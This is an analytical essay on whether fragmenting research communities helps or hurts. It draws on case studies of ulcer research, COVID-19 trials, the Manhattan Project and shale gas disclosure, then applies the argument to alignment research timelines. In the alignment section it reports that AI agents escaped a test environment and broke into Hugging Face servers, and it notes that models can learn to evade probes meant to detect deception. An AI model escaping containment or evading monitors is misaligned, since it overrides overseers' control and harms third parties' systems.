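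A few people kept pursuing the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. When he and Barry Marshall published the discovery in the early 1980s, most of their colleagues didn't believe it. Marshall then drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers repeated the work, and Warren and Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman estimates that the field wasted 30 years on the worse treatment.

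Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that the field had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published. This was therefore probably not a larger version of the story of the four medical researchers, in which one misleading result reached everybody at once. They searched the text of 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. By contrast, 145 contained the string "acid".

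They also counted all the English-language papers in the medical database PubMed that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria. They found 10 from 1943 to 1953 and 13 from 1954 to 1964, about 0.4 percent of papers on ulcers in each period. If Palmer's study had ended an active line of research, this share should have fallen. But the counts are very small, and most of the 10 earlier papers were about other matters, such as infections after an ulcer had burst.

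Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons why the bacterial hypothesis declined. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their findings. In the 1940s, surgeons learned to treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which worked well. When ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, many doctors blamed stress. By then researchers were considering several contributing causes rather than simply choosing between two theories.

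When a mistake is widely read, it is also more likely that some reader will spot it. Two researchers had pointed out the importance of the silver stain in 1940, and Palmer cited their paper. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a field would normally drop a theory outright because of one flawed study. Usually some researchers object, and the resulting controversy preserves the variety of theories. They think clear historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find, since the ulcer case had seemed to be the only prominent one.

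Their evidence covers one language, one database and about a decade, and citation records from the time are too sparse to measure Palmer's influence directly. It also does not show how the hypothesis lost its supporters before 1943. Early failures to reproduce results may have discouraged bacteriologists in the way Zollman's model describes, but nobody has shown that more of them would have persisted if they had heard less from one another.

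Early agreement on the wrong causes certainly led to a long delay here, of three decades or more, but poor communication contributed to it. Lykoudis was just the kind of isolated supporter who is supposed to rescue a theory in a sparse network, yet for decades his results made no difference because they didn't reach enough people. Cutting more links would hardly have helped him, but paying one laboratory to look for the bacteria again, with the right stain, might have.

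### COVID-19 treatments

Researchers looking for COVID-19 treatments had to work quickly because patients were dying and because an outbreak could end before a trial had recruited enough patients. Doctors in Wuhan testing the antiviral drug remdesivir had enrolled 237 of the 453 patients they needed when the city's outbreak subsided, so their results were inconclusive.

Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, found that one register listed 8,165 randomized trials by February 2022. Only 17 percent had reported results, though some of the others were still running.

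Most trials were too small to settle anything by themselves. A trial needs about 906 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 15 percent, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. At least half of the randomized trials registered by early April 2020 planned treatment groups of 134 or fewer. Janet Woodcock, who headed drug evaluation at the US Food and Drug Administration, said that only 5 percent of more than 400 trials were both randomized and large enough, as Applied Clinical Trials reported in *Where Are the Therapeutics to Combat COVID-19?*

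Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) give a more generous estimate in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* They examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. Of the 194 they could judge on every criterion, 30 percent asked a new question, had a sound design and recruited patients on schedule. They set no minimum size, but they required that neither doctors nor patients know who was receiving the treatment, a requirement the most influential trial of the pandemic would not have met.

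That trial was RECOVERY, which tested several treatments at once in British hospitals. Its organizers wrote the protocol in two days, according to *COVID-19 clinical trials*, and 176 National Health Service organizations took part. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that doctors randomly assigned 11,303 patients between March 19 and June 8, 2020. On June 5, the organizers announced that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine did not help, 78 days after the first patient was assigned. On June 16, after 89 days, they announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed help with breathing, as Lester, Sahin and Pasyar (2020) recount in *The use of dexamethasone in the treatment of COVID-19*.

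The table shows the share of patients who died within 28 days, calculated from the counts in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*.

| Patients | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Receiving no oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |

A trial with 134 patients in each group would have had only about an 8 percent chance of detecting the overall difference, and little chance of showing that the benefit was limited to patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Among patients who needed neither, the higher death rate with dexamethasone could be due to chance, even in a trial as large as RECOVERY.

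### Splitting patients and withholding results

Dividing patients between small trials doesn't by itself destroy information. Suppose that seven trials each have 134 patients per group and test a drug that really lowers mortality from 20 to 15 percent. If they all follow the same protocol and combine their data, they are as informative as a single trial with 938 patients per group. The chance of detecting the benefit falls as fewer of them share their results:

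| Trials that share their results | Chance of detecting the benefit |
|---|---|
| All seven | 81% |
| Four | 58% |
| Two | 33% |
| One | 19% |

Splitting patients among trials caused problems that sharing the results afterward couldn't fix, although in principle the whole loss comes from not sharing. Trials often measured outcomes differently, which made their data harder to combine. Hutchinson and colleagues found 63 trials that differed from an earlier one only in the main outcome. For example, some recorded the time until death and others the share of patients who died. Researchers could have agreed in advance to use the same outcomes and pool their data, but few did.

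Major medical centers also competed for trial participants while sick people elsewhere in the US had no trial to join, according to Woodcock in Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul-Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System, Woodcock Says*. *External control arms* reports that of the 516 randomized trials registered in roughly the first 100 days of 2020, about 30 percent never began recruiting and only about 10 percent had published results by mid-October, when RECOVERY had already been reporting results for four months.

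Uncoordinated groups also converged on the same fashionable idea instead of testing a wide range of treatments. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* found that by June 2020, 132 of 562 randomized trials were testing hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine. If each of the 132 had a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly favoring a useless drug, about three would have done so. These trials used up patients who could have helped to test other treatments.

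Doctors had also agreed on hydroxychloroquine too early. In March 2020 they gave it to about 85 percent of hospitalized patients in data from Spain and roughly half of those in the United States. Patients who took it outside a trial provided little reliable evidence about whether it worked. By May, though, American use had fallen to about 7 percent, as worries about safety grew and the World Health Organization suspended its own trial of the drug. RECOVERY then showed clearly that the drug did not work, and use fell further.

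Findings about effective treatments also spread quickly. American hospitals sharply increased their use of dexamethasone in the month of the announcement, before the full results appeared in a journal. In a survey of hospitals in 49 countries, the share of patients on oxygen who received steroids rose from between 25 and 30 percent to about 70 percent by May 2021. Glasziou and colleagues estimate that dexamethasone saved between half a million and two million lives. The failure to pool patients and results seems to have done more harm than the few months in which doctors relied on hydroxychloroquine, because it slowed the search for every treatment, including those that worked.

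The RECOVERY trial pooled all its results while testing a variety of treatments. An early version of its protocol compared four drug treatments with a single group of patients on usual care, whereas four separate trials would have needed four such groups.

The trial did keep its interim results from the doctors in participating hospitals. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* explains that an independent committee examined these results and would release them only if the evidence on mortality was strong. Doctors therefore couldn't abandon a drug because of a few unlucky weeks. This gave each treatment some of the protection that missing links provide in Zollman's simulations, but with little delay, because the committee saw all the data and could act as soon as they were convincing.

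RECOVERY had advantages that many researchers lacked, including a national health service and many patients. Its main outcome, death within 28 days, was also easy to count. A field that disagrees about what counts as success couldn't simply copy the trial's design.

### The Manhattan Project

The American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War took parallel development further than almost any other project. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and nobody knew which method would produce enough material for one. Expert opinion about the methods changed several times, so officials built full-scale plants for several at once instead of waiting to see which worked best.

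At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant used magnets to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and another did so by forcing uranium gas through fine barriers. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. Both routes succeeded in time. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used uranium, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium.

The Manhattan Project explored a variety of methods because its leaders paid teams to pursue each one. They restricted communication to keep secrets from the enemy, not to maintain that variety. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss their work fairly freely.

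Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The secrecy rules between sites had kept this from them, and Los Alamos had to send people to explain the danger.

Another separation delayed the work itself. The physicist Philip Abelson was working for the US Navy, largely outside the Army's project, on another method of enriching uranium. His process used heat and could enrich uranium only slightly, so it looked inferior to the other methods. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned how far Abelson had got and realized that the process could do the first part of the job, supplying the other plants with slightly enriched uranium. Groves had a plant built within months and later regretted that they had not thought of this sooner.

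This resembles the remedy game in Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which groups had to combine two lines of work. The project's teams had developed the pieces separately, but nobody could combine them until someone had seen both. That delay probably did more harm than any early agreement between the teams, because the project had already protected its main alternatives by funding them.

Los Alamos also continued work on an unpopular approach without isolating the people doing it. Most of the laboratory's effort initially went into a design that fired one piece of bomb material into another, while from 1943 a small group worked on squeezing the material with explosives. In 1944 measurements showed that the first design wouldn't work with plutonium from the Hanford reactors, and the laboratory moved much of its staff to the second. Open discussion within the laboratory made it easier to redirect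 people quickly.

The project had exceptional funding, and its leaders could order people and factories to change direction. Its success therefore shows only that parallel work with limited communication can meet a deadline, not whether freer communication would have finished the work sooner overall. More openness might also have helped rival governments, a risk that none of the models of scientific communities includes.

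### Shale gas companies forced to share

Pennsylvania law suddenly obliged companies extracting gas from shale to share what they knew, although they had no common deadline. These companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well to fracture the rock, and the mixture affects how much gas comes out. From February 2011 they had to report their chemicals to the state regulator. Competitors could seldom see these reports, because a visitor usually had to make an appointment weeks ahead and could inspect only about 25 paper files a day. In April 2012 the state began requiring companies to post the information on a public website.

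In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) obtained the earlier reports and compared the mixtures used in 4,862 wells. They knew when each mixture had become public, so they could distinguish a company that might have copied a rival from one that had arrived at a similar mixture independently. They scored the similarity of each pair of wells from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (indistinguishable mixtures). Different companies' mixtures were more alike if the earlier one was already public when the later company fractured its well. This held after the researchers allowed for the passage of time and the distance between wells.

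Companies also gained from copying productive competitors. Wells produced more gas if their chemicals resembled those in the published mixtures of productive companies, but resemblance to mixtures that were still secret made no detectable difference. For one company in northeastern Pennsylvania, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of resemblance to good published mixtures would raise predicted output in the first six months from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot of well, an increase of 29 percent. The same move in the amount of fluid would raise it by 16 percent.

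This result needs explaining, because a mixture should work equally well whether a company copied it or found it by chance. Fetter and colleagues suggest that publication also revealed where a rival had used the mixture, which helped companies apply it in similar rock. As evidence, they found that companies benefited only when their mixtures resembled published ones used in the same region.

To measure innovation, they compared each mixture with those in the 1,000 most recent wells and called it experimental if it didn't belong to any cluster of similar mixtures. The share of wells that were experimental fell from 6.6 percent before the website became compulsory to 3.8 percent afterward. It fell especially sharply among the most productive companies, whose experiments rivals were most likely to copy. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn see the same trade-off here as in their model of free-riding, in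 which sharing spreads discoveries but discourages people from making them.

The fall in experiments is less certain as evidence than the copying is, because it comes from comparing periods before and after the law, and companies might have experimented less anyway as they learned which mixtures worked. Fetter and colleagues found that changes in the price of gas didn't explain the fall. Some of it may also be due to copying, since a company that replaces its own unusual recipe with a rival's popular one no longer counts as experimenting. The community loses variety either way, but weaker incentives to innovate would explain only some of the loss.

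Companies can benefit from copying as soon as they drill their next well, while the losses from running fewer experiments build up over years as discoveries go unmade. Disclosure would therefore probably help an industry that had to produce as much gas as possible within a year or two, but it might not help one with decades ahead of it. Fetter and colleagues do not try to calculate the net effect. Researchers who earn credit by publishing might also not cut back their experiments as much as these companies, which were commercial rivals and could profit from secrecy.

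The harm also depends on how much a field still has to learn. In a separate study, Steck estimated that once the industry had resolved much of its early uncertainty, the prospect of learning from others was too weak to reduce companies' investment. When uncertainty was greater, that prospect could substantially reduce investment and slow learning across the industry. He found that public tests of the technology could then increase both investment and learning, which would let companies keep sharing what they learned.

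## Alignment research and the time it may have

Alignment research resembles the early shale gas industry in that most of its uncertainty still lies ahead and many of its researchers work for commercial rivals. It is also small, with roughly several hundred to a thousand full-time researchers, depending on whether one counts company staff who train products to behave well. Applying the models to this field requires estimates of how freely results move between researchers, how long the researchers have, and how long they need to settle a question. There is some evidence about the movement of results and a great deal of opinion about the time left, but nobody seems to have measured how long the field takes to settle a question.

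### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety here means work on controlling capable systems and preventing disasters, while ethics covers present harms such as biased decisions. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83 percent of collaborations were within one of the two communities.

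The gap is real, but some of the other figures are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but this mostly reflects the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people lie on most paths whatever they work on. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent. A better sign of separation is that only 17 percent of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 22 percent after shuffling.

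Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of the links in the models. Anyone can read a conference paper, so two groups that never collaborate may still see all of each other's results. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which need not mean a lack of intellectual exchange. They left out preprints, where much alignment research appears, and did not map the links between alignment agendas.

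The best guide to the agendas themselves is Arb Research's annual review, whose data appear online as *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). It counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 that address corrigibility, the problem of building a system that doesn't resist correction or shutdown. The number of people varies far more than the number of agendas. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models' outputs, mostly at the large companies. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), a page of the same review, estimates between 2 and 20 for an agenda in which weaker models supervise stronger ones.

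The published part of the field looks like a dense network whose members can see one another's papers, and most of them work on the same kind of method.

### What the companies share

Most of the missing links are around the companies, which don't have to publish what they find. Some of the organizations in Arb Research's review were active in 2025 but published no technical safety work that the reviewers knew of. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one person's account of one company, and it is now two years old.

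A more recent dispute at OpenAI, in October 2026, concerned contact with people outside the company. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and a detailed report followed in late August. On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

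ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the two sides explain the dismissals differently. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the underlying disagreement as being about how staff can work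 with outside evaluators.

The public statements don't show which account is right. The researchers also said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement within the company. If they are right about that, results will spread less freely, whatever the reason for the firings.

Companies keep results private for commercial and sometimes security reasons, not to preserve variety, so this kind of secrecy is not deliberate fragmentation in the models' sense. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that China could probably steal the recipe for training a very capable AI researcher. That is a reason to guard the recipe, but much less of a reason to guard a finding that some safety method has failed, because rivals could use that finding without learning how to train a stronger model. The same document may contain both, however.

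### How long the field may have

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades. According to Digg, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on November 25, 2026 that the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50 percent, and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.

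| Forecast by | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff | Probably 2027 |
| Expert panel | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it comes this century |

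The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. The panel's AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The panelists were forecasting when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it did. Both forecasts could be reasonable, with Legg's milestone arriving in 2027 and the panel's in 2040.

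By May, AI had almost reached the panel's year-end forecast on one question with a clear answer. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the best system would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters who are right about the next year may still be wrong about 2050.

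If the chance per year is constant, each forecast implies a rough average wait. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel's AGI would arrive before 2100, and a 50 percent chance that, if it did, it would arrive by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, or roughly 2 percent a year, and an average wait of 47 years. Legg's forecast of 65 percent over 13 months implies an average wait of about one year.

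The deadline for alignment research is the point after which more research can no longer change the outcome. It could come before AGI if companies commit early to a way of training later systems, or after AGI if people can still correct the first such systems. Lifland and colleagues see the greatest danger in using a misaligned AI researcher to build its own successors. The calculations below therefore use three lengths of time, which are three years (close to Hassabis's forecast), ten years, and twenty-five years (close to the panel's median).

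### Separate agendas or common plans

People who want more variety in research usually want researchers to start from different assumptions, and seldom ask them to keep results private. Singer and Garzino Demo favor teams of AI agents organized in semi-independent clusters whose members approach the same evidence with different methods. They also observe that most alignment research assumes a single powerful system that might pursue the wrong goals. If so, many agendas that look different could fail for the same reason. However, Arb Research's review includes several agendas on aligning many AI systems at once.

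In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer's questions for a December 2025 workshop include whether researchers move too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and today's language models, and whether "agents" are a good way to think about AI. Separating existing groups further wouldn't answer these questions if the groups had all learned the same way of thinking.

Roytburg and Miller want closer contact between safety and ethics researchers. They propose shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and research that combines the two communities' methods. For example, auditors looking for bias could use safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal workings. Their figures show that the communities are separate, but not that the separation has slowed either of them down. Roytburg and Miller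 also don't consider whether closer contact might reduce variety.

In *A Note About Differential Technological Development* (2022), Nate Soares argued that some alignment research needs serial time. Its steps depend on one another, so adding people doesn't shorten it much, and anything that brings AGI closer takes away years that can't be replaced. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* points out that people can aim their work better when a danger is close, because they know more about it, but that work that sets a field's direction or builds its skills is more valuable early.

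Soares's and Ord's arguments affect the choice of network, though neither was writing about networks. On Ord's view, a field with twenty-five years left could let groups develop separate ideas for a while and connect the groups later, since nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like, but a field with three years left should already be connecting them. Soares's argument makes delays in communication more serious, because a delay between two serial steps postpones everything that follows.

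Lifland and colleagues would rather postpone the deadline, and they call for an industry-wide pause or slowdown followed by an international agreement. More time would make either kind of network more likely to succeed, and it would help most with work that has to be done in sequence.

### From years to rounds

If a round of alignment research takes three months, there are 12 rounds in three years, 40 in ten and 100 in twenty-five. Zollman's communities of six needed around 200 rounds or more, so by this simple count even a fully connected field would seem to have no chance of finishing in time.

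But his simulations took so many rounds because he made the two methods almost equally good. If the better one succeeded 51 percent of the time instead of 50.1, a researcher would need about 12 batches of results to become nearly certain, instead of about 1,150. Because the number of rounds depends on that choice, only the ratio between the time left and the time the field would need to settle carries over to a real field.

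Nobody knows how long alignment research takes to settle on an answer, so the table compares three hypothetical fields. With dense connections, the quick field settles in half a year, the middle one in two years and the slow one in six. Cutting links doubles these times, a milder delay than the fivefold one assumed earlier for Zollman's ring. As in his communities of ten, the dense network is eventually right 89 percent of the time and the sparse one 97 percent. Each entry is the chance of settling on the right answer in time.

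| Field | Years left (exact or average) | Dense, known date | Sparse, known date | Dense, random end | Sparse, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3 | 89% | 97% | 75% | 70% |
| Quick | 10 | 89% | 97% | 85% | 88% |
| Quick | 25 | 89% | 97% | 87% | 93% |
| Middle | 3 | 89% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| Middle | 10 | 89% | 97% | 73% | 65% |
| Middle | 25 | 89% | 97% | 82% | 83% |
| Slow | 3 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
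| Slow | 10 | 89% | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Slow | 25 | 89% | 97% | 70% | 60% |

If everyone knew the deadline, the sparse network would be better in six of the nine cases. But the forecasts are so far apart that the deadline is closer to random, and with a random deadline the sparse network has a clear advantage only in the quick field with ten years or more. In the middle field with twenty-five years, the two networks are almost tied. In the slow field with three years left, the choice of network hardly matters, because neither is likely to finish.

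Someone unsure whether timelines are short or long should average each network's chances of success under the two timelines, rather than average the timelines themselves. Suppose the average time available is equally likely to be three years or twenty-five. In the quick field, the mean of fourteen years would favor the sparse network by about four percentage points. Averaging the chances of success instead gives both networks 81 percent, because the sparse network's losses on the short timeline cancel its gains on the long one. In the middle field, the same method puts the dense network ahead by 64 percent to 54.

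When the deadline is random, the break-even formula implies that the longest delay a gain in reliability can justify is the average time left multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the higher reliability to the lower.

| Gain in reliability | 3 years left | 10 years left | 25 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 99.1% to 100% (100 simulated researchers) | 10 days | 1 month | 3 months |
| From 89% to 97% (ten simulated researchers) | 3 months | 10 months | 26 months |
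| From 56% to 70% (four medical researchers) | 8 months | 27 months | 5.6 years |

With the middle row's gain, Legg's forecast would justify a delay of about one month, and the expert panel's forecast would justify about four years. People who agree about the models could therefore disagree about fragmentation just because they expect AGI at different times.

### Why fragmentation may cost more

The most direct harm of separation is that groups pool their results late, and these delays add up when the work is serial. Suppose a solution takes five steps, each done by a different group that needs the previous group's result. If the groups pool their results once a year, a finished result waits six months on average, and the four handovers add two years. Pooling every three months cuts the added time to six months, which is still twice the delay allowed in the middle row of the table with three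 years left.

Separate groups need not wait so long between exchanges. If they exchange results monthly, the same handovers add only two months, which fits the experiments in which people did best with intermittent contact. But groups that share everything once a month are hardly separate by the standards of academic research, where writing and publishing a paper often takes longer. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger argument against long separations than against short ones.

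Duplicated work is a growing problem because AI has made ideas easier to generate without making them equally easy to test. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI, but also a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

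When tests are scarce, accidental repeats leave fewer for new ideas. Suppose a field has 40 untested ideas and can run 40 tests in a year. If isolated groups choose ideas at random, they will test only about 25 of them, some more than once. A second test of the same idea can expose a fluke, but here chance decides which ideas are tested again. A coordinated field could repeat the tests where a mistake would matter most, and would know that it had repeated them. Groups can avoid much of this duplication by sharing their plans, even if they share nothing else.

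The gain in reliability may also be small. With three years left, the gain for 100 simulated researchers would justify a delay of only ten days. If the alignment field counts as one community of several hundred people, cutting its links would gain almost nothing.

However, a community in the models consists of the people who might test a particular idea, which for a small agenda may be 2 to 20 people. The simulations found the largest gains in small groups with little evidence. But these agendas could also lose the most from duplicated tests. A grant that continues after a few bad results could protect them while still letting everyone see those results.

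### Why it may still be worth the delay

The case for sparse networks is strongest when evidence is noisy, and much of the evidence in alignment research is. In the medical example, where each trial provides little information, the gain from not sharing would justify an eight-month delay even with an average of three years left. The testing bottleneck strengthens this argument, because researchers who can run few tests have to judge their ideas on thin evidence.

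But isolation protects a field only from noise that differs between groups. If every group relies on the same misleading benchmark, isolated groups will still make the same mistake. For noise that does differ, twenty guaranteed trials protected the better treatment more than isolation did, without removing any links. Twenty tests of a promising but disappointing method may be a lot when tests are scarce, but isolation also requires extra tests, since it works by getting more people to keep testing.

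A wrong consensus matters more if nobody can undo it. Suppose the field wrongly agrees that a method is safe, and a company uses it to train a system that people can no longer correct. If that outcome is three times as bad as the right answer is good, then with three years left, raising reliability from 89 to 97 percent can justify a delay of about 16 months instead of 3. Even serious fragmentation could then be worthwhile on a short timeline.

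This argument assumes that an undecided field does no harm, which depends on what the companies do in the meantime. If they wait until researchers agree, indecision is much better than false confidence. If they go ahead anyway, an undecided field and a mistaken one may lead to the same disaster, and then only the chance of having the right answer in time matters. The case for patience is therefore strongest when there is some way to pause, and weakest in a race, where a patient field will mostly have no answer when someone deploys the system.

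AI agents could make this problem easier by shortening each round. If they made every step of alignment research twice as fast, the middle field in the table would need one year instead of two if densely connected, and two years instead of four if sparsely connected. If the deadline stayed the same, the field could be more fragmented and still finish in time.

The deadline would probably come sooner, because the same agents speed up work on AI itself. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. METR's own range for the total acceleration, including other causes, is 1.3 to 3. If the deadline depends on how far AI has advanced, it approaches 1.7 times as quickly. Alignment researchers then get more rounds before the deadline only if their own work speeds up by more than that.

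Whether AI lets the field fit in more rounds of research before the deadline depends on how much of each round goes into tests and checks. Suppose that half of a round goes into thinking, reading and coding, and half into tests and checks. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the second, the round takes 55 percent as long, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. The field can then fit in about 7 percent more rounds before the deadline than it could have without AI. If tests and checks take up 70 percent of the round, research is less than 1.4 times as fast, and the field can fit in about 19 percent fewer rounds than it could have without AI.

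Evidence on how scientists use AI doesn't show which case is closer for alignment. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. They found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science, and they warn that gains on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow. Hall (2026) made a similar point about physical experiments in the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Alignment researchers have an advantage, since most of their experiments run on computers and AI agents can carry out many of them. Checking their work may be harder to speed up, because they are often asking whether they can trust an AI system.

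### Success without a common measure

In all the two-theory models, researchers agree on what a success is. A patient recovers or doesn't, and every doctor counts the result the same way. Alignment researchers often lack such a shared measure, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet and they have to use substitutes. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 people, describes how these substitutes fall short. Models can learn to evade the probes meant to detect their internal states. Evaluators use a fraction of the computing power that a deployed system has. Some benchmarks rely on expert graders whom the models already outperform.

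Researchers are less likely to lock in on a single theory when they disagree about what counts as success. If one group regards a result as a failure and another regards it as irrelevant, it won't make them both give up the same approach. Much of the variety in alignment research probably survives for this reason, since people start from opposite assumptions about what an advanced AI would be like. They resemble the stubborn researchers in Zollman's later simulations, who often never reached agreement when they also had few links. Cutting links between alignment groups might therefore add delay without much more protection against lock-in.

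A field can still crowd into one approach without agreeing that it is best. The companies hire hundreds of people to improve their models' outputs because their products need that work, and a researcher who doubts the approach may still take the job. Limiting the exchange of results would not help, because funding causes the crowding. Paying people to work on neglected problems would address it directly.

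Many agendas aren't rivals either. A system may need both well-specified values and a willingness to accept correction, so the field may have to solve several problems instead of choosing one agenda. This makes reliability more valuable. If two parts are both necessary, and a dense field has an independent 89 percent chance of getting each one right while a sparse field has 97 percent, the dense field gets both right 79 percent of the time and the sparse field 94 percent. If the groups work on the parts at the same time, the same deadline of three years on average justifies a delay of about six months instead of three months. But this calculation allows no time for fitting the parts together. As in the remedy game, separate groups might solve every part and still fail because they ran out of time to combine them.

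The shared benchmarks that Roytburg and Miller propose would make the field more like the models. They suggest, for example, a test that requires a system to resist attempts to make it misbehave while treating different groups of people fairly. Researchers could compare results more quickly on such a test, but they would all depend on it being right. Roytburg and Miller cite a complaint about "safetywashing", in which benchmark scores stand in for the qualities people care about. Using several independent benchmarks would reduce that risk, even with all the results public.

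The models fit best where the field asks narrow questions. For example, researchers can agree in advance on how to test whether a particular probe still detects deception after an AI model has trained against it, and a few groups could settle that within months. The quick field in the table is a reasonable picture of such work, and there might be time for a short period of independent testing even now. The models fit less well for questions such as whether corrigibility or better-specified values will matter more for a system that nobody has built. Researchers might never settle that by sharing results, so there may be no settling time to compare with the time left.
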